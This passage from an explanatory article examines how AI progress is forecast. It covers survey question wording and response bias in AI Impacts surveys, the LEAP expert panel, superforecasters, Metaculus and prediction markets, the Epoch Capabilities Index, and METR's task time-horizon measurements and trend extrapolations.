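The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before they gave a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult job in mind when they reached the main question. People in the HLMI group went straight to "every task" and may have pictured something closer to an average task. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the preliminary questions for a random half of the FAOL group.

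The curve fitting may also contribute. Half of the FAOL group gave probabilities for fixed years, the last of which was 2073. Their median answer for that year was 10%, so for most of them the date when the chance reaches 50% has to be extrapolated from the gamma curve.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one question, pools the answers with equal weight, and takes the median of the curves instead of their mean. This gives a 20% chance that machines could do all human work by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling makes it harder to quote only the more convenient number. Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the later one. But 2073 is a compromise between two very different sets of answers, and nobody knows which set is closer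 to what researchers would say after careful thought.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The answers also depend heavily on whether respondents are given a probability and asked for a year, or the reverse. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who named probabilities put it at 2057. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a difference in the same direction.

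The raw answers contain the same inconsistency. The median answer for the year in which the chance of HLMI reaches 50% was 2043, but the median answer for the chance of HLMI by 2043 was 30%.

One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% or 90% implies that there is such a year. A sceptic has to name one anyway, but can answer 0% when the question gives the year and asks for the chance. Neither version is clearly better. AI Impacts uses both in equal numbers and combines the results, so the 2047 date depends partly on that mix. If the survey had asked everyone for years, the headline date would have been about seven years earlier.

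These effects make any single date from the surveys unreliable, even as a record of what researchers believe. Many people probably have no settled belief about a question they have rarely considered, and form one in response to the wording.

### Who answers

A response rate of 15% means that the result describes all invited researchers only if the other 85% think much the same. Suppose that respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average and that everyone else would have said 40%. The average for the whole group would be

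0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%

which is almost the same as the non-respondents' view. The low rate isn't unusual, though. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, was about half as large again as the 2023 one but had a response rate of only 4%.

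AI Impacts tried to prevent bias by describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, which gave people with strong opinions about AI risk less reason to opt in. After a pilot that offered payment to a random group of 1,003 people but not to another 1,003, it also offered $50 to everyone in the main survey. Of those who started the survey, 95% reached the end, and at least 90% of those who saw a given question answered it.

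The project then looked up details of people who hadn't replied and compared them with those who had. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so this can't have moved the averages far. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the overall rate, and people who had studied for their first degree in Asia took part at 84%. In every survey, people who studied in Asia have expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who studied in North America, so correcting for their lower participation would make the HLMI date somewhat earlier.

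People who already believe in a dramatic future for AI may also be more likely to respond. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample. The project's most direct test of this bias concerns human extinction, the topic of public criticism such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The median respondent gave advanced AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad, and the figure was the same among those who had thought little about the social effects of such AI. This is evidence against bias in the extinction figure, but it doesn't rule out bias in the dates.

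The more serious gap may be at the companies that build the most capable systems. AI Impacts finds its respondents through publications, and these companies now publish less at the venues it uses. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think company staff are probably underrepresented. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. If the same split applies to dates, a sample with more company staff would give earlier ones. Company staff know more about unreleased systems, but they have a financial and professional stake in rapid progress, so their dates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

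### Building AI and forecasting it

Machine-learning researchers know how to build AI, but most don't study investment, the supply of chips and electricity, or government policy, which also affect when AI will reach some level of ability. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in many subjects have forecast poorly, and that their own respondents disagree so widely that only a few can be close to the truth. Researchers can also misjudge which tasks are hard for AI. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems, but by 2026 AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics.

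Few respondents had thought much about timelines. That is reassuring about bias, but it also makes their answers weaker evidence about timing, because most were giving a quick opinion on an unfamiliar question in a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

The average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate if people's errors are independent, because overestimates and underestimates then tend to cancel out. But AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same product launches, so many of their errors are likely to be shared. Question wording also causes shared errors. If a question pushes everyone's answer later, surveying more people only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted average.

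AI Impacts makes a more modest case for its results. It argues that governments and companies already act on assumptions about the future of AI, and that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is making the decision. Grace adds that the numbers are rough estimates, better treated as a reason for more careful study than as something to act on directly.

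### How the answers change

Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves. AI Impacts has kept the main questions almost identical since 2016 and mixes the different wordings the same way each time. A distortion that affects every survey equally shifts all the dates but affects the differences between them much less.

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, during which ChatGPT launched. AI Impacts questions a new sample each time, unlike the Forecasting Research Institute with its LEAP panel, so some of the change could in principle come from a change in who responded. The four venues added in 2023 don't seem to be the reason, because NeurIPS and ICML authors still made up 58% of that year's respondents and their opinions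 were very similar to those of the full sample. Asking for a probability produces later dates, but the change was larger than that effect. Even the respondents asked for a probability in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Many of these tasks were already expected within a few years in 2022, so their dates had less room to move. But of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey also included, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016, even though the forecast for HLMI moved earlier over the same period.

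The trend so far is weak grounds for predicting that the next survey will give an even earlier date. The HLMI date has changed only three times, and most of the total change came in one revision. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it started to move earlier. And if researchers already expected to revise their forecasts in a particular direction, they should have done so at once.

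The results also go out of date quickly. The 2023 survey appeared in a journal two years after researchers answered it, though a preprint came out within months. The answers from December 2024 were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. At the rate implied by METR's estimates for early 2023 to early 2026, the length of task that the best AI systems could complete would have doubled more than four times in those 21 months. Researchers' forecasts changed substantially in the fourteen months after mid-2022, and they may have changed again since researchers gave the 2042 date.

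## What do repeated panels, superforecasters and prediction markets add?

AI Impacts surveys new people each time and can't tell which of them are good at forecasting. In a repeated panel, the same people answer questions for years, so when the answers change, people have changed their minds. If some questions are about the near future, the organisers can also check the answers and learn whose forecasts to trust. Another approach is to ask superforecasters, who already have a record of accurate forecasts.

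### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years, with new questions roughly every month. The panel has about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

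LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part in the second round. That is about four in five of the experts, compared with one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024. The comparison favors LEAP because its members had already agreed to join.

Some of the panel's questions resolve quickly. In late 2025 the median expert forecast that the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, but the score still came years earlier than the median expert forecast.

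LEAP also asks how uncertain each person is, which makes it possible to separate doubt from disagreement. For a group whose members count equally,

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central estimates

If one panellist's forecast for an event centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, then their individual uncertainty and their disagreement contribute equally to the variance of the combined forecast. Each contributes 10² = 100, because both centres are 10 years from the average of 2050. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found roughly this even split across the panel's early questions, so about half of the uncertainty would remain even if the experts resolved all their disagreements.

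### The panel's forecast for AGI

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

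A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher bar than the 90th-percentile professional in LEAP's main definition, and panellists who had the footnote's bar in mind would probably have given later dates.

The requirement that the system be on sale also matters, because a government ban on its release could delay AGI in LEAP's sense even if a company already had the system. In Wave 9, held in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access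 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released them.

Wave 8 shows how the panel's views on AI's importance changed over nine months. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. Both groups came to expect a larger impact from AI, but their answers don't show how far their AGI dates moved,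 if at all.

### A share of votes is not a probability

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, AI is an effective collaborator in many fields. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

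The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the actual state of AI. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, though it hadn't asked how likely each scenario was.

The two numbers can be very different. Let p be a forecaster's probability that progress really is rapid, a the share of panellists who would then choose the rapid scenario, and b the share who would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The share the forecaster should expect is

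s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

This always equals p only if a is 100% and b is 0%, so that all panellists recognise rapid progress when it happens and none think they see it when it doesn't. An answer of 23% corresponds to a probability of only 7.5% if a is 60% and b is 20%, but to 40% if a is 50% and b is 5%.

People also may not have reported this average. Someone might see a 51% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 49% chance that nobody will. That person could reasonably answer 51%, the average share, or 100%, the most likely share.

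The institute asked about votes because no official body will announce that AI progress was "moderate", whereas a vote produces a result that the institute can use to score and reward forecasts. When critics objected, one of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. In December 2025 the institute changed the wording, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

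The AGI question also resolves by a vote but avoids this mistake. It asks for the probability that more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, so the answers are probabilities. But respondents are still forecasting a panel's verdict, and LEAP is due to end in 2028, so anyone who says 2050 is guessing how a hypothetical panel would vote. Such a panel might also argue for years over a borderline system, as people did over GPT-6 Astra.

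Wave 5 asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the institute's blog post about that wave. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the post leaves out important qualifications that appear in the full report.

### What superforecasters have shown they can do

Superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

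That is an impressive advantage, but 2047 is about 25 times as far away as those 300 days, and nobody has a long record of accurate forecasts at that distance. Skill at forecasting elections and wars may also not carry over to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most. In Wave 8, however, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

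AI systems can now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026, one became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters scored slightly higher than the ten best AI systems in a separate contest that summer, but the difference was far too small to be significant. AI systems could make frequent forecasts of AI progress very cheap. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, nobody yet knows how well they do on less ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did much worse on conditional questions than on standard ones.

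### How Metaculus works

Metaculus combines its users' probability curves into a community forecast that anyone can check at any time. Users can revise their forecasts whenever they like, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. It also scores the forecasts. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that scoring encourages people to be accurate and keep their forecasts up to date.

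Scoring rules of this kind reward honesty. With a logarithmic rule, someone who gives an event a probability q scores ln q if it happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. If the person really believes that the probability is p, the score to expect is

p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says so can expect a score of about −0.61. Someone who believes 70% but says 95% can expect −0.93, because the penalty for being confidently wrong is so large.

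This incentive is weak for AGI because a user may wait decades for a score. The question has four conditions, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same ones. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which expert judges try to expose it through text, images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems. The exam and programming conditions are easy for the models of late 2026, so the forecast now depends mostly on robotics and the Turing test.

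Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of July 2032 in one 2025 reading, with the middle half of the probability between November 2027 and December 2041. By late October 2025, the median was June 2033 and the middle half ran from October 2028 to June 2045, according to a Metaculus page by Anthony (2020). In March 2026 the median was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The median was thus only two months later than in the first reading, though the range widened by about two and a half years between the first two readings.

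Metaculus users have changed their minds much more about an easier milestone, the first "weakly general" AI system. In early 2020 they expected it around 2050. They later brought the date forward to January 2026, but a more recent copy of the page from Longterm Wiki gives April 2028.

### Forecasts with money at stake

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 40 cents, the price implies roughly a 40% chance of the event. Anyone who thinks the chance is 50% can expect to gain 10 cents by buying, and these purchases push the price up until it reflects what traders believe.

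The mechanism works badly over long periods because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose that a contract pays out in ten years, that a trader believes the event has a 60% chance, and that money elsewhere earns 4% a year. The contract is worth

$0.60 ÷ 1.04¹⁰ ≈ $0.41

to the trader today. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, is worth about 27 cents. The trader will therefore buy the first contract only below 41 cents, and the second only when the first costs more than 73 cents. Any price in between could persist even if every trader believed 60%. Interest on deposits would narrow this range, but AGI has a further problem: it might change the economy so much that traders care less about winning the money.

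Manifold has a market on the Metaculus question where users bet with play money. In April 2026 its expected date was 2036, but only 23 people had traded. An expected date is an average, so a small chance of a very late arrival pulls it later than the median. The 2036 date therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Metaculus's 2032.

Traders can also bet on whether a forecasting question is a good test for AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, they bet on whether the system that meets the four conditions will be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. Seven traders put the chance that it won't at 76%.

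### Does it matter who is asked?

LEAP's experts reach a 50% overall chance of AGI only in the later 2050s, about a quarter of a century after the Metaculus median. The definitions explain some of this gap. LEAP's is stricter in requiring a system to beat professionals in every desk job, but looser in leaving out robotics, which Metaculus requires. The rest may come from who takes part, since the institute invited people for their standing in their fields, whereas Metaculus users choose the questions that interest them.

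Profession seems to matter less. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They used LEAP's three scenarios but asked directly for the probability of each. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances. Forecasts differed much less between groups than within them.

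The study also found that people's long-term economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. So a modest growth forecast is poor evidence that the forecaster expects slow AI progress.

Forecasts differ little between professions, but the heads of AI companies are a clear exception. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of such predictions. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, but Karger and colleagues recruited staff directly from such companies and found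 only small differences between groups. Company leaders may therefore be unusual even within their own industry.

A February 2026 survey had a much narrower sample of 59 people who attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, and agreed to share their answers. Many people enter this field because they think dangerous AI could arrive within their lifetimes, so this group is likely to give earlier dates than AI researchers in general. But its members have probably thought about timelines far more than most of the researchers AI Impacts surveys, so their answers are useful, though not as an estimate of what experts in general believe.

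Small groups that follow the evidence closely can also react faster than a large panel. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, Eli Lifland moved the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post from November 2026, welcomes such updates but warns that some people may be overreacting. It puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The LEAP and Metaculus forecasts from the spring predate METR's estimate.

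## How are test results turned into a trend in capability?

In 2026, Eli Lifland moved a forecast by three years because of METR's measurement of AI progress, which used a version of an index that combines many tests. Forecasters need such an index because a single benchmark rarely stays useful for long. When ARC Prize introduced its ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, though it scored 70.3% on the standard one.

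A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. ARC-AGI-3 reached that point in eight months on the adapted set-up. Lee recounts that MMLU, an exam on subjects from history to law, lasted longer. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, when random guessing would have scored 25%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. They can't legitimately score much higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers responded with harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% about a year later. Scores on different exams aren't directly comparable, so each new test starts a new trend.

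Percentages can mislead even before a test saturates. If every puzzle is still too hard, a model can improve a lot while its score stays near zero. Near the top, the score has little room to rise. A straight line through the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March and November would pass 100%, an impossible score, before the end of the year.

Two research groups have built scales meant to outlast any one test. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, and METR measures AI systems against the time people need for the same tasks.

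### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare students who answered different questions. Each AI model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

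score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the difficulty scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%.

Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit a large table of scores. This works as long as the benchmarks have some models in common. Suppose model X scores 27% on an easy test and model Y scores 88%, so Y is three units more capable than X. On a harder test, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 88%, so Z is three units above Y. Z is then six units above X, even though the two never took the same test.

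The formula depends only on differences, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, and an index value of 150 does not mean a model is 15% more capable than one at 130. How much a point adds to a test score depends on the test. With an illustrative slope of 0.1 per point, ten points raise a test score from 50% to 73% and another ten raise it only to 88%, so the index can keep rising steadily while the test score levels off.

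*A Rosetta Stone* found that estimated capability had risen in a roughly straight line over time, although the calculation uses no information about dates or computing power. More recent estimates suggest that progress has sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The blog post *METR Time Horizons* says that progress on the index became about twice as fast in early 2024.

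The index's ranking of models seems fairly secure. *Messier* (2026) found a similar ranking by applying a simpler version of item response theory to a separate collection of results. The distances between models are less secure, because they depend on the assumed curve. Under this curve, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 88% to 95% on tests with the same slope. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Scores on some benchmarks also don't follow the assumed curve. MMLU scores, for example, stop near 93%, so without a correction, a model that answers every valid question correctly would look weaker than it is.

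Another difficulty is that people design new benchmarks with current models in mind. If they mostly wrote tests for skills that were improving fast, the index would rise faster than capability in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and AI companies have focused their training. It found none on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though the data there don't go back far enough to rule one out.

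### How METR measures a time horizon

An index point has no meaning outside the index. METR wanted a unit that people already understand, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time a task takes a human expert. METR's blog post on the paper explains that length is a sensible measure of difficulty because AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) seemed to have more trouble stringing steps together than doing any one of them. The time that human experts needed also predicted well which tasks the models of early 2025 would complete.

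METR first times people on the tasks it uses to test AI systems. Its current public method, version 1.1, uses 228 self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single slow worker less influence than an ordinary average would. For two people who need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

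Next, METR connects the AI model to software that lets it use tools and work through a task step by step. Staff test this setup on a small set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set and check the results for cheating.

The third step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. Let t be the human time for a task and h the model's 50% time horizon. The predicted chance of success is

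p(t) = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

with the same S-shaped function σ as in Epoch AI's index. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. Each halving of the task's length raises the term inside the brackets by β, so a large β means that success falls off sharply as tasks get longer.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. The function σ reaches 0.8 when the term in brackets is ln 4, or about 1.39. For a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6,

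log₂(h/t) = 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.31

h/t = 2^2.31 ≈ 5

t ≈ 120 minutes ÷ 5 = 24 minutes

The difference can be much larger. METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first is almost 11 times the second, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.4.

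METR's formula is a convenient summary of results, but it doesn't explain why models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it, on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, with a curve that assumes a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work. The two curves ranked models almost identically. But under a constant risk, the 50% horizon is always about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8). For Opus 4.5, that assumption would have given an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

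### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

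METR measures a task's length by how long it would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. A professional who already knows the code would often be faster, so the task would count as shorter if measured by their time. METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it. A thousand separate mathematics problems that take an hour each count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task is more like repairing a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what has already failed.

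Many uses of AI need far more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. For the two-hour model above, the formula would give a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. That estimate would depend almost entirely on the far end of the curve, where a few faulty tasks could change the result drastically. To measure it reliably, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

### The trend since 2019

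METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the time it takes for the horizon to double. This doubling time has shortened as METR has added newer models and harder tasks.

| Estimate | Period or tasks covered | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, March 2025 | Models from 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
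| Version 1.1, January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| Update of November 2026 | Old and new task suites | 3.6 months |

Measured in hours, the recent growth is very large. The readings for the first four models below come from METR's version 1.1 release. A correction two months later lowered some of the recent readings.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
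|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR could barely measure Mythos Preview's horizon. To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and very few were hard enough for Mythos to fail. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR stopped giving precise figures above that length.

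The problem had already appeared with Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the month it would take.

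Kinniment and colleagues published an update in November 2026 that raised this ceiling. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the originals, as well as more open-ended ones, and that models did worse where the work called for judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information for the update's main figures, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months.

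### What follows if the trend continues

A common next milestone is a working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would have to double

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 times

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 24 months | March 2028 |
| 4.3 months | About 15 months | Mid-2027 |
| 3.6 months | About 12 months | March 2027 |

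The projected date for a month-long horizon depends as much on the starting point as on the growth rate. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, a doubling time of 3.6 months puts that date in July 2027. If it was 55 hours, the same doubling time puts it in September 2026, which passed without any report of a month-long horizon.

GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check on these rates. The horizon would have grown from 16 to 40 hours by August or September 2026 at the two faster rates, and by December at the seven-month rate. Astra came out in early September, which favours the faster rates, although METR measured it with different tasks. The older trend had already begun to look slow. Ajeya Cotra of METR calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Astra's horizon was about twice that in early September.

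All these dates are for the 50% horizon. If the slope stays at 0.6, the 80% horizon reaches one month 2.3 doublings after the 50% horizon does, which adds about eight months at the fastest rate and 16 at the slowest. Converting a month-long horizon into a date for AGI also requires an assumption, which METR's data can't provide, about how long a task an AI must be able to do before it can replace a skilled worker.

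### Estimated human times

The whole scale is based on how long tasks take people. When METR released version 1.1, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

If METR overestimated every human time by 50%, every horizon would also be 50% too long, but the doubling time would not change because the ratio between any two horizons would stay the same. A percentage error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the doubling time. Suppose the true human time rises only as the recorded time to the power 0.8. When the recorded time doubles, the true time then rises by a factor of 2^0.8, an increase of about 74%, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 3.6 ÷ 0.8 = 4.5 months.

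In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. METR counts only the times of people who finished a task. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some experts fail. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

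The analysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than a typical expert. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true horizon is growing faster than METR reports.

### The choice of tasks

A time horizon also depends on which tasks METR includes. Version 1.1 of the test added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These shifts make the trend line steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Part of the apparent acceleration therefore came from the change in tasks.

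Benchmarks built outside METR show similar growth rates but very different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated a doubling time of about five months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which is close to METR's figure for a similar period. But it estimated a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's estimate, and 24 minutes for GPT-4, compared with METR's four or so. METR has also found exponential growth in other subjects, with different horizons. The claim that the length of task AI can do on a particular test is doubling every few months is therefore much better supported than the claim that AI can do 12-hour tasks.

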